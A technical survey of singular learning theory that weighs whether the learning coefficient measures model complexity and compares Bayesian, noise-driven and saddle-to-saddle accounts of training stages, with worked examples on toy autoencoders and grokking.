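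The pattern, from five runs per setting, is what we would expect if $\lambda$ measured effective complexity. But each training choice could have changed accuracy and degeneracy through separate mechanisms, and Lau and colleagues say they don't know whether the Bayesian link to generalisation holds for ordinary training.

Another approach is to make the problem harder and see whether the estimate rises. Lakkapragada (2025) did this for three kinds of model in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*.

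The first was a polynomial with adjustable coefficients, fitted to 500 points generated by another polynomial of the same degree. Degrees ran from 1 to 1,000. This is a regular model, so $\lambda$ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates fell below that, and fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. This is probably because many directions are almost flat. For inputs between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, changing the coefficient of $x^{20}$ by 1 changes the output by less than one millionth, which is too little for a sampler at ordinary settings to detect. The small sample also matters. At degree 1,000 there are 1,001 coefficients, but 500 points can constrain at most 500 directions, so the learning coefficient of the training loss is at most 250, while the theoretical value is 500.5. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different coefficients can give the same function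 on a restricted interval, which would make the model singular. That can't be right, because two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points.

The second model multiplied a 100-dimensional input by two matrices, with $r$ hidden units between them. Theory gives $\lambda=100r-\tfrac12r^2$ when the true matrix has rank $r$. Ignoring any constant term, the fitted curve was $87.3r-0.43r^2$, which has the right shape but is about 12% too low.

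The third was a ReLU autoencoder that compressed 100-dimensional data lying in an $r$-dimensional subspace. Its estimated coefficient rose almost linearly with $r$ ($R^2=0.998$), though there is no theoretical value to compare it with. But Lakkapragada also gave the network a middle layer of $r$ units, so each step in $r$ added about 256 weights. The linear rise may therefore reflect the size of the network as much as the difficulty of the task.

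### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who had worked on generalisation in neural networks, disputed the claim that the coefficient measures complexity in a forum post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023). Neural networks can represent many functions that fit their training data but fail on new data, yet training usually finds functions that do well on both. Skalse thinks this must come from a preference for simple functions. Singular learning theory gives a preference for degenerate parameters, but in his view its theorems don't connect degeneracy to simplicity.

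His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

Skalse argues that, given the single data point $(1,1)$, $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient, because $\theta_1$ alone produces it and the other 14 parameters have a lot of freedom. The model would therefore learn $x^4$ rather than the constant function 1, which is simpler and the more natural guess.

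The example doesn't quite work, because $\lambda$ is the same whether the true function is $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ or $x^4$. The rules for sums and products give $\lambda=\tfrac52$ when the inputs vary, and $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$ with only his one data point. When the inputs vary, the multiplicity does differ, from 7 for the constant to 11 for $x^4$, so the volume is still larger for $x^4$, but only through the much slower $\log\log n$ term.

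Lau and colleagues, replying to Skalse in an appendix, supply an example that does work. Let $f_1$ be a simple function such as the identity, let $f_2$ be a random lookup table, and let the model be

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x),\qquad 0\le w\le1.$$

If $f_1$ is the true function, the minimum is at $w=1$, where the loss rises quadratically, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If $f_2$ is the true function, the minimum is at $w=0$, where the loss rises as $w^{16}$, and $\lambda=\tfrac1{16}$. By this measure, the lookup table $f_2$ is less complex than $f_1$ for this model. Lau and colleagues therefore accept that $\lambda$ measures complexity relative to a model, and that a bias towards low $\lambda$ can't by itself explain why networks tend to learn simple functions.

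Skalse also found results about unlimited data uninteresting, since classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation in that case. He called the Bayesian error result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the preferences built into the model. He did not object to treating SGD as roughly Bayesian, which many others consider the weakest point.

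### What survives

In the comments on Skalse's post, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than classical statistics would allow can generalise at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, if one can justify the large-sample limit, the variance condition and the step from Bayesian error to ordinary test error. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He conceded that the theory gives no deep reason for this, and that popular accounts had led some readers to think it did. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

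Murfet still saw some progress on the second question, because the theory reduces it to asking why networks have low coefficients on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction was relevant. Another commenter offered a partial answer: when a small network generates the data, a larger network that fits the data has unused units and therefore a lower $\lambda$. Skalse replied that this helps only if small networks describe the world well. He does expect low $\lambda$ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but as a fact about those networks that doesn't follow from the theorems.

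*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, objects to Skalse's claim that the theory ignores how parameters map to functions, because $\lambda$ depends on that map as well as on the true distribution and the prior. Both are right in a sense, since the map determines $\lambda$ but the theorems hold for good and bad maps alike. In the lookup-table model, the excess error is about $1/(16n)$ if the true function is the table and $1/(2n)$ if it is the identity. The $\lambda/n$ result is correct in both cases, but the model would still be a poor choice for a world in which simple functions are common.

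So Skalse's main point holds: a low coefficient is not evidence that a network computes a simple function. It does still indicate that the function takes little information to specify in that architecture, and the coefficient still determines a Bayesian learner's error rate.

In a later criticism, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the estimates are useful but doubts that singularities explain them. Almost any small change to the loss removes an exact singularity, and in a network with many parameters the theorem may need an enormous sample before it applies. His example is a two-matrix network fitted to a weight matrix from a real model. The exact coefficient depends on the matrix's rank, which is the number of its singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) that are not zero. In real weight matrices most of these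 values decline gradually, with no gap between large and negligible ones. Vaintrob reports that the predictions based on rank then fail badly, though he leaves out most of the calculation.

The bit-counting argument holds even without exact singularities. At any tolerance $\varepsilon$, $-\log_2V(\varepsilon)$ still counts bits, and one can ask how many more bits are needed to halve $\varepsilon$. One can therefore read an estimate made at finite settings as complexity at a chosen resolution.

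### Comparing solutions and comparing architectures

The same code can describe two solutions in the same architecture trained on the same data. The solution with the higher $\lambda$ takes more bits to specify, and it is reasonable to rank the two by estimates of $\lambda$ made with the same settings. Most such comparisons are between checkpoints from a single training run, where the estimates are subject to errors if a checkpoint is not at a minimum.

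Two architectures can have different values of $\lambda$ even when they compute the same function. A single $2\times2$ matrix fitted to the zero function is a regular model with four parameters, so $\lambda=2$. The two-matrix network computes the same function with $\lambda=\tfrac32$. If both models meet the theorem's conditions, the second will have a lower Bayesian error, even though its function is no simpler. Estimates of $\lambda$ are even harder to compare across architectures, because the sampler usually needs different settings. For the Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues used step sizes that differed by a factor of more than 300 between the smallest and the largest.

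Lakkapragada mentions a case where such a comparison would mislead. On a sine-fitting task, a wide ReLU network that had memorised its training data had a *lower* estimated coefficient than a small model built from sine and cosine functions, which generalised. The $\lambda/n$ result doesn't favour the memorising network, because it concerns the excess over the lowest achievable population loss. A network can be in a very degenerate region of its training loss and still predict new data badly.

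## What theory says about gradient descent near degenerate minima

A larger volume gives a region more posterior probability, but it cannot directly attract SGD, which follows a single path that may never come near the region. If SGD does prefer degenerate regions, the cause must be local, either the noise from random batches or the gradient itself. Theorists have studied both, and the two tend to change complexity in opposite directions.

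### Batch noise is not Bayesian noise

According to Cullen and colleagues, SGD would sample from something like the posterior if its steps were small, its batches were much smaller than the dataset, and its gradient noise had the same strength in every direction and at every point. It would then approximate Langevin dynamics, which combines the gradient with uniform Gaussian noise. In the long run, it would visit parameter settings with the frequencies given by a tempered posterior, in which the data have more or less influence than usual.

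The noise condition fails even in a very simple model. Let $f(z)=p(w)z$, where the input $z$ has mean square 1 and $p$ is a polynomial in the weights. Suppose that the true function is zero, so the labels are pure noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$. With squared error, the gradient on one example is

$$z\,\big(p(w)z-\xi\big)\,\nabla p(w).$$

At a perfect fit, $p(w)=0$ and this gradient averages to zero, but its covariance is $\sigma^2\,\nabla p\,\nabla p^{\top}$. The Hessian there is $\nabla p\,\nabla p^{\top}$, so the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, and SGD has no noise in any direction where the Hessian is zero. Langevin dynamics would keep moving the weights in those directions. Guillaume Corlouer and Nicolas Mace derive this relation in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, near critical points of models that are analytic in the weights and linear in the input.

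Uneven noise can also keep SGD from reaching equilibrium. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), SGD often settles into a steady state with persistent currents, in which the distribution of weights stays the same but individual runs keep circulating through it. Langevin dynamics with uniform noise has no such currents once it reaches the posterior.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that a modified posterior still applies. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material whose geometry depends on $\lambda$. For a single region, they derive a steady-state distribution proportional to $e^{-\gamma L/D}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and $D$ measures how easily SGD moves there, which is a posterior with a local temperature. But the derivation treats $D$ as one number for all directions and $\lambda$ as constant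 within the region, so it can't describe a move between regions with different $\lambda$. In the 2026 published version, they restrict the claim to plain SGD and add that the steady state may not exist.

### Larsson's descent through the zero set

Uniform noise is unrealistic, but it allows a precise answer to one question: where does a noisy path go once the training loss is already zero? Larsson studies the equation

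$$dX_t=-\beta\,\nabla V(X_t)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_t,$$

where $V$ is a nonnegative analytic loss, $B$ is Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) and $\beta$ is large, which corresponds to a low temperature or a small learning rate. The path starts on the zero set, where $V=0$. The strong gradient keeps it close to that set, but the noise still moves it along the set.

Larsson divides the zero set into strata, each containing the points with the same $\lambda$ and multiplicity $m$. One stratum is deeper than another if its $\lambda$ is lower, or if their $\lambda$ values are equal and its $m$ is higher. The result suggests that the path moves into successively deeper strata until it reaches the deepest one it can reach without leaving the zero set.

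Larsson's main example has two parameters:

$$V(x)=x_1^{2k_1}x_2^{2k_2},\qquad k_1>k_2.$$

The zero set consists of the two coordinate axes. Away from the crossing, $\lambda=1/(2k_2)$ on the axis $x_2=0$ and $\lambda=1/(2k_1)$ on the axis $x_1=0$. The axis $x_1=0$, which has the smaller $\lambda$, is the one that traps the process.

To see why, start on the axis $x_2=0$, away from the crossing. Noise makes $x_2$ fluctuate rapidly around zero while $x_1$ changes slowly. For a fixed $x_1$, the fluctuations have a density proportional to $e^{-\beta V}$, and the average of $\beta V$ is $1/(2k_2)$, which is the $\lambda$ of this axis. The gradient pushes $x_1$ with force $-2k_1\beta V/x_1$. Inserting the average gives

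$$dx_1\approx-\frac{k_1}{k_2}\,\frac{1}{x_1}\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB.$$

So $x_1$ drifts towards zero, and the drift grows without limit near the crossing. The loss is constant along the axis, so the drift comes entirely from noise perpendicular to it. The low-loss valley around the axis has a width proportional to $|x_1|^{-k_1/k_2}$, so the path drifts towards the wider part.

On the other axis, $x_1=0$, the same calculation gives a drift of $-(k_2/k_1)/x_2$, which is too weak to hold the path at the crossing. For example, when $k_1=2$ and $k_2=1$, the mean squared distance from the crossing falls by 2 per unit of time on the axis $x_2=0$, so a path that starts at $x_1=1$ reaches the crossing after 0.5 units on average. It then wanders along the axis $x_1=0$, where its mean squared distance from the crossing grows by 1 per unit of time. It can return to the crossing but can't escape along the axis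 $x_2=0$. If $k_1=k_2$, both axes have the same $\lambda$, and the crossing traps the path because it has the higher multiplicity.

### What the theorem proves

This calculation is heuristic, and Larsson's theorem concerns something more abstract than the path. For a smooth test function $f$, define the energy form

$$\mathcal E_\beta(f,f)=\int|\nabla f(x)|^2\,e^{-\beta V(x)}\,dx.$$

Such forms, called Dirichlet forms, describe how a random process spreads. Larsson proves that for functions that vary only along a given stratum and are zero near all deeper strata, $\beta^{\lambda}(\log\beta)^{1-m}\,\mathcal E_\beta$ converges to an energy form on that stratum. The limit defines a random process with continuous paths. Within the area under study, that process can leave the stratum only by reaching a deeper one.

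Larsson does not prove that the original process converges to these limits, or that one can join the processes on separate strata into a single process. The method also requires uniform noise and an analytic loss, so it doesn't cover SGD's real noise or networks with ReLU activations. It does extend to weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, and to connected sets of local minima.

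Larsson's theorem also takes a different limit from Watanabe's. It describes the empirical loss on a fixed dataset as the learning rate shrinks, whereas Watanabe's describes the population loss as the sample grows. The two losses can have very different learning coefficients, as in Lakkapragada's test with a polynomial of degree 1,000 and 500 data points. A training path could therefore descend to a low $\lambda$ that reflects a shortage of data, and there would be no particular reason to expect good generalisation. Larsson suggests that the descent may help explain generalisation, but connecting the two limits remains an open problem.

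### The same valley with real batch noise

We can put SGD's noise into the example with $k_1=2$ and $k_2=1$ by taking $p=x_1^2x_2$ in the simple model above. On the axis $x_2=0$, the batch noise acts only on $x_2$. With learning rate $\eta$ and batches of one example, $x_2$ fluctuates with variance of about $\eta\sigma^2/2$, and the gradient then moves $x_1$ at a rate

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}\approx-\eta\sigma^2x_1^3.$$

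SGD also drifts towards the crossing but slows as it gets closer. Reducing $x_1$ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as long as reducing it from 1 to 0.1. On the axis $x_1=0$, both the gradient and the noise vanish, so SGD stops moving there.

Corlouer and Mace saw both effects in simulations of similar models. When a line of minima had one direction in which the loss rose quadratically, SGD zigzagged along the line to its most degenerate point, where the posterior also concentrates. When every direction was degenerate, runs got stuck at points all along the line, even though the posterior concentrated at one point and no barrier separated them from it. In one-parameter models, SGD could cross a barrier from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one if the learning rate was high enough, but it never crossed between two degenerate minima during the simulations. These models had only one or two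 parameters, but they refute any general claim that SGD ends up where the posterior concentrates.

### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

Stages can also arise without noise. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in at least one direction. Training slows down near a saddle, and the loss stays nearly constant until the parameters move away. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is training that passes near a series of saddles.

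Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the basic case, a linear network with two weight matrices. They split the target matrix into modes, each pairing one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs. The singular value $s$ is the strength of the mode. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the weights start out aligned with the modes, each mode evolves separately. It has one weight $a$ in the first layer and one weight $b$ in the second, and its loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$. When $a=b$, the learned strength $u=ab$ obeys

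$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. The time needed to grow from $u_0$ to $u$ is

$$t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\,\log\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}.$$

Suppose the target has two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, and both start at $u_0=10^{-6}$. With $\tau=1$, the times are as follows.

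| Strength of the mode | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.12 | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 |

The loss starts at 5, drops to about 0.5 as the network learns the stronger mode, and stays there until the weaker mode starts to grow visibly. During this plateau, the network computes the best rank-1 approximation. If both modes start at $10^{-12}$, the half-learned times become 4.79 and 13.82, so the plateau is longer, but each rise takes as long as before. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a similar result, that the time spent near each saddle grows with the logarithm of the inverse starting size, while the time spent moving between saddles does not.

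Saxe and colleagues found that their formula also fitted simulations from small random weights, where the modes do interact. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that training deeper linear networks visits saddles of increasing rank, but they proved only the passage between the first two. They expect no such sequence when the starting weights are large, because the network then begins close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) still describes the full sequence in deep networks as a conjecture, although later work has proved that deep matrix factorisation passes through approximately low-rank solutions.

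### From modes to neurons and attention heads

For ReLU networks, existing theory mostly covers the first escape from a saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses that escape and cites experiments that found several plateaus.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a broader account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They prove that any critical point of a narrow network gives critical points of a wider one that compute the same function, for instance by duplicating a hidden unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies. They also prove that identical units stay identical under noise-free training. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time, then start to behave like one with an extra unit. The unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, so these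 two results apply to transformer attention layers.

Their analysis of training dynamics is narrower, covering two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their incoming weights. It finds a different cause of stages in each. In linear networks, all units grow together along the strongest mode of the data. In quadratic networks, which include a simplified form of attention without the softmax, the largest unit grows fastest. The simplest version of this growth is $dv/dt=v^2$. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the second has reached only 0.038 when the first reaches 1.

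This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Giving all the modes equal strength removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in simplified attention. Adding heads also shortened them, because more random starting values leave smaller gaps between the largest ones, while adding units to a linear network had little effect. The theory also predicts that large random starting weights generally prevent this kind of learning, and that tanh networks probably don't follow it in general.

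### What SGD noise changes in linear networks

Saxe's equation has no batch noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, add it. For two weight matrices and noise-free labels, they find that the variance of the noise acting on a mode is proportional to

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,(s-u)^2u^2,$$

where $B$ is the batch size. The noise is almost zero before the mode begins to grow, peaks when the mode is half learned, and disappears when the mode is complete. In deeper networks the peak comes somewhat later but still before the end.

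Noise therefore affects how long the stages last, but not their order. In experiments with a six-layer linear network, SGD learned five modes in the same descending order as gradient descent, but more slowly. After training with noise-free labels, the distribution of each mode's strength collapses to a single point, as it does without batch noise. With noisy labels, the distribution is approximately Gaussian around the correct value.

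The derivation assumes that the modes stay aligned and the layers stay balanced, but Corlouer and colleagues found that alignment does not always hold. The continuous-time equation also predicts the speed of learning inaccurately. In one comparison, its solution reached all the modes in 30 units of time, while actual SGD took 200. The result about the order is more secure than any prediction of timing because it rests mainly on the experiments.

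### Noise that removes units

Batch noise can also make a network simpler by driving weights to zero. If the gradient pushes a weight $\theta$ away from zero at rate $\mu\theta$ and the noise has size $\zeta\theta$, the average of $\theta$ grows. But $\log\theta$ drifts at rate $\mu-\zeta^2/2$, so almost every path shrinks to zero when $\zeta^2 > 2\mu$. Similarly, if a sum of money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each day with equal probability, its average grows by 5% a day, but the typical sum shrinks by about 5% a day.

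*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) proposed that gradient noise draws SGD towards simpler subnetworks, in which units vanish or become copies of one another. In *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) argue that units merge in discrete steps. During a merger, the units have merged in some training runs but not in others, so the variation between runs briefly spikes. They report the predicted sequences of spikes in small networks and in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, though the statistical support varies between experiments. With AdamW, a common variant of SGD, weight decay also drives the mergers. Part of the theory assumes that the number of separate groups of units does not rise on average.

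### Telling the explanations apart

| Account | What drives the change | Complexity rises as loss falls | Complexity falls at constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian free energy | More data | Yes | Only if the constants first favour the more complex region |
| Langevin dynamics on the zero set | Uniform noise | No | Yes |
| Saddle-to-saddle | The gradient, from small starting weights | Yes | No |
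| Stochastic collapse | Batch noise | No | Yes, and it may even raise the loss |

The Bayesian and saddle-to-saddle accounts both predict that complexity rises in steps, so seeing such steps doesn't favour either one. The order of the steps may not distinguish them either, because strong modes reduce the loss most and a Bayesian learner would usually add them first too. But the accounts describe different parts of the loss landscape. Saxe and colleagues note that linear networks have no local minima except the global ones, so these networks plateau at saddles, whereas the free energy formula compares regions around minima.

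A rise in the *estimated* coefficient is equally ambiguous. One example is a single mode of strength 1, with loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, sampled with the settings of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, $n\beta=21.7$ and $\gamma=100$. At the saddle $a=b=0$, where the loss curves up in one direction and down in another, perfect sampling gives an estimate of about $-0.05$. After the network has learned the mode, the estimate is about 0.15. The estimate therefore rises at a transition that gradient descent can produce without any noise.

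Changing the training settings would be more informative. If we match SGD to the posterior by counting the examples processed, as Elliott and colleagues do, doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps before each transition, and halving the learning rate should leave that number unchanged. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics predicts roughly the reverse. Halving the learning rate should double the number of steps, and batch size should matter only through the noise. It also predicts that smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus logarithmically.

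Falls in complexity at constant loss are harder to explain with the saddle-to-saddle account, in which training adds units and no mechanism removes them. Such falls may occur, since the estimated coefficient falls during some stages of training in transformers trained on regression. One could restart training from a checkpoint just before such a fall, without weight decay, using full-batch gradient descent, full-batch gradient descent with added uniform noise, and ordinary SGD. If the fall occurs in all three runs, noise isn't necessary. If it occurs with either kind of noise but not without noise, Larsson's mechanism is a plausible explanation. If it occurs only with ordinary SGD, the explanation must involve the structure of batch noise.

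## Small networks in which the transitions can be checked

Such experiments are easiest to interpret in a network whose solutions are already known. Chen and colleagues studied the small autoencoder used earlier as an example of a Bayesian switch. They calculated its loss exactly, identified solutions where training pauses, and compared the posterior with SGD on the same loss landscape.

### Six features in two dimensions

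The autoencoder has six inputs and a middle layer of two units. Its output is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b),$$

where $W$ is a $2\times6$ matrix and $b$ contains six biases, which makes 18 parameters. Each column $W_i$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one input number, or feature. Elhage and colleagues introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Superposition works best when few features are active at once. Chen and colleagues use the extreme case, in which each input has exactly one nonzero feature, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

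If feature $i$ has the value $x$, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x\,W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)$. With a bias of zero, this output is zero whenever the arrows $W_i$ and $W_j$ are at least 90° apart. Four arrows of length 1 at right angles therefore reconstruct four features perfectly, but the network does not represent the other two. With five arrows in a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are only 72° apart, so each feature also activates its neighbours' outputs. A bias of $-0.28$ removes most of this interference, and the arrows lengthen to 1.17 to compensate for the bias. The network then represents a fifth feature but reconstructs the first four slightly less well.

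Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. The ones they know of fall into 18 families, many of them variants of the square. A feature without an arrow can have a positive bias of $\tfrac1{12}$, which makes its output a constant guess and slightly lowers the loss. A corner of the square can also have a bias so negative that its output never activates. The network then stores fewer features, and its weights can vary more freely.

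| Solution | Loss | Exact $\lambda$ | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1111 | unknown | 5.30 |
| Square, one positive bias | 0.1042 | unknown | 5.76 |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.71 |
| Pentagon, one positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.91 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.03 |

Each exact value of $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can change somewhat without affecting the loss, and the whole figure can rotate. That leaves 14 of the 18 directions, so $\lambda=7$. At the hexagon only the rotation is free, so $\lambda=\tfrac{17}{2}$. If a pentagon has a positive bias, that bias has one best value and the sixth arrow must have length zero, so again only the rotation is free.

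The estimates are 6 to 17% too high where the true values are known, even though Chen and colleagues chose the step size by hand for each group of solutions and discarded chains that escaped to lower loss.

### The posterior changes polygons

Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior at many dataset sizes, using ten datasets at each size, to see which polygon has the most posterior probability. They sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows and the number of positive biases. The posterior shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, and the free energy formula had predicted the shift at 601.

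In a second check, with only five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon. The square with a positive bias has a lower loss than the plain square but never dominated, as the formula predicts. The method has a limited range, because with fewer than 400 examples many posterior samples lay too far from any known polygon to classify reliably, and at 4,000 the sampling chains got stuck where they started.

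This is good evidence that the formula can work at modest sample sizes, but the match at 601 is closer than the calculation justifies. The prediction includes only the constants that come from the prior and omits others, such as those from the curvature at each solution. The paper is also inconsistent, because its likelihood contains a factor of $\tfrac12$ that its loss omits. If the sampler used the likelihood as written, the loss gap is halved and the same formula puts the switch at about 1,300 examples.

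Chen and colleagues call such an event a Bayesian phase transition. They define it as two regions swapping places in the ranking by posterior mass, even if neither is ranked first.

### SGD takes a different route

The SGD runs used 1,000 training examples in batches of 20. Each run started close to a square because Chen and colleagues wanted it to pass through several high-loss solutions as the loss fell. The loss plateaued at the values they had calculated for known critical points and dropped quickly in between. The estimated coefficient rose at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". In one run, a square with a disabled corner and two positive biases became a square with one positive bias and then a pentagon.

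They also started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at 100 examples, and these paused at the same loss values. The estimates for the most degenerate squares were negative because the sampler escaped to solutions with lower loss, but they were still in the right order. Only seven runs from one set of 30 random seeds had a transition.

A dynamical transition is a move by SGD from one critical point to the next. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that for every dynamical transition in training, a Bayesian transition exists between the same two solutions at some sample size. They don't claim that every Bayesian transition has a dynamical counterpart. By their calculations, all the dynamical transitions they observed had a Bayesian counterpart except two, for which the result was inconclusive.

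The evidence from the posterior and the evidence from SGD overlap less than this suggests. SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition confirmed in the posterior. It did move from a square to the pentagon, but for six features the formula predicts that transition at about 380 examples, where the posterior samples are hard to classify.

SGD also moved from the plain pentagon to the one with a positive bias, and here both coefficients are known. With these values, the formula makes the plain pentagon more probable below about 1,590 examples and the other solution more probable above that. At the 1,000 examples used for training, the plain pentagon is about 30 times as probable, so SGD moved to the less probable solution. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that a switch exist at some sample size. Almost any drop in loss with a higher $\lambda$ meets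 that requirement, including those in saddle-to-saddle training. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the posterior and SGD visit many of the same solutions, but it gives little reason to think that SGD moves between them because the posterior does.

### Twenty more seeds

A replication posted on a forum in 2026 used the same kind of autoencoder and tracked the effective rank of $W$, which measures how evenly the arrows use the two hidden dimensions and equals 2 when they use both equally. The effective rank was expected to plateau near 1.81 and then jump to 2.00, but it did so in only about a quarter of 20 seeds. In runs with a clean jump, the estimated coefficient was consistently higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

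The replication's figure of a quarter is close to the seven in 30 of the original experiment, but the comparison is rough because the replication defined a transition differently. Larger networks may vary less between seeds. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that in large versions of the model, the final loss and the measure of how many features the network represents hardly varied from seed to seed. Those measurements describe only the end of training, so the networks could still have taken different paths to it.

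The replication's more damaging result came from changing the sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network stores exactly two features, one for each dimension, so there is no superposition and no jump. Yet the estimate drifted about three times as much during training as it did at 0.7, the setting of the main experiment. The estimate also changed too late to detect the emergence of features, which happened at around step 700. Its measurable change accompanied the much later jump in rank.

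These results show that the estimate cannot be used on its own to tell when a circuit is forming. Someone who saw only the curves would have expected the larger reorganisation at 0.3.

The replication doesn't refute the polygon results, because it neither sampled the posterior nor compared its estimates with exact coefficients. The theory would also predict some drift at 0.3, since a network that learns two features from nothing still moves to a less degenerate solution. Lower sparsity makes features active more often, so the same change in the weights raises the loss more. At finite sampler settings, steeper directions contribute more to the estimate, which may account for part of the threefold difference. The estimate is still useful for confirming a transition that another measurement has already located, and the replication's author recommends using it this way.

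### Grokking: two solutions with the same training loss

On the polygons, complexity rises as the loss falls. In grokking, the interesting change comes after the training loss is close to zero. The network memorises its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly learns to generalise. The standard task is addition modulo a prime $p$, where sums wrap around as on a clock with $p$ hours. There are only $p^2$ possible pairs of inputs, and the network trains on a fraction of them.

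Cullen and colleagues explain grokking as a move between two solutions that fit the training data about equally well. They propose that the memorising solution has a higher $\lambda$, so the generalising one has a higher posterior probability, although SGD reaches it late. To support this, they derive $\lambda$ for both solutions in a network with $2p$ inputs, $K$ hidden units that square their input, and $p$ outputs.

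For the memorising solution, they assume that the first layer has hardly changed from its random starting values. Only the output weights then count as parameters, and the network is linear in them, so $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which they affect the loss. For the widths of interest this gives

$$\tfrac12p(2p-1)\;\le\;\lambda_{\text{mem}}\;\le\;\tfrac12pK.$$

For the generalising solution, all the weights count. Their general formula for squaring networks becomes

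$$\lambda_{\text{gen}}=\tfrac12K(3p-1).$$

Their main experiment has $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$. The memorising coefficient lies between 2,783 and 27,136, and the generalising one is 80,896, which is the opposite of the proposed order. Cullen and colleagues allow that if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units, that smaller number replaces $K$ and lowers the generalising coefficient. The network would have to use fewer than 344 units, about a third of the total, for the generalising coefficient to fall below even the upper limit for memorising.

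The value of 80,896 is also too large to be the coefficient of the training loss, which is what SGD minimises. Training on 40% of the pairs gives 1,123 examples with 53 outputs each. At an ordinary solution these can constrain at most 59,519 directions, so the coefficient can't exceed 29,760. The two formulas also describe different models, one with a frozen first layer and one without, and unfreezing that layer can raise the coefficient of the memorising solution. The formulas therefore don't establish the order of the two solutions, and the case for that order depends on measurements.

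### What the estimates show during grokking

Cullen and colleagues averaged 100 training runs and found that the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed and training accuracy stayed the same. The sampler used only training examples, so the curve reflected a change that was not visible in training accuracy. Similar curves appeared for other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

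The trace of the Hessian followed almost the same path as the estimate until the end of the transition, after which the estimate fell further and the trace rose. The estimate's absolute values mean little, since changing the sampler's settings on one trained network changed them by orders of magnitude.

An earlier experiment compared memorising and generalising networks more directly. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, trained networks of one design either on addition modulo $p$ or on a random table of answers, which a network can only memorise. The estimated learning coefficient grew in proportion to $p$ for addition but roughly as $p^2$ for the random tables. For random tables up to $p=25$, it differed from the number of memorised answers only by a constant. At larger $p$, the memorising networks clearly had higher estimates,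 as the basin account requires, although the two groups were learning different functions.

The two studies disagree about how width affects the estimate. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that larger networks had only slightly higher estimates, and that networks with four to seven separate circuits for the task had estimates within about 10% of one another. Cullen and colleagues found that the final estimate grew in proportion to width, even though networks of every width learned to generalise. They conclude that widening a network does more than add idle units. The architectures and sampler settings differed, so it isn't clear which result would hold in other settings. This matters for the formulas above, because the proposed order depends on a generalising network leaving much of its width unused.

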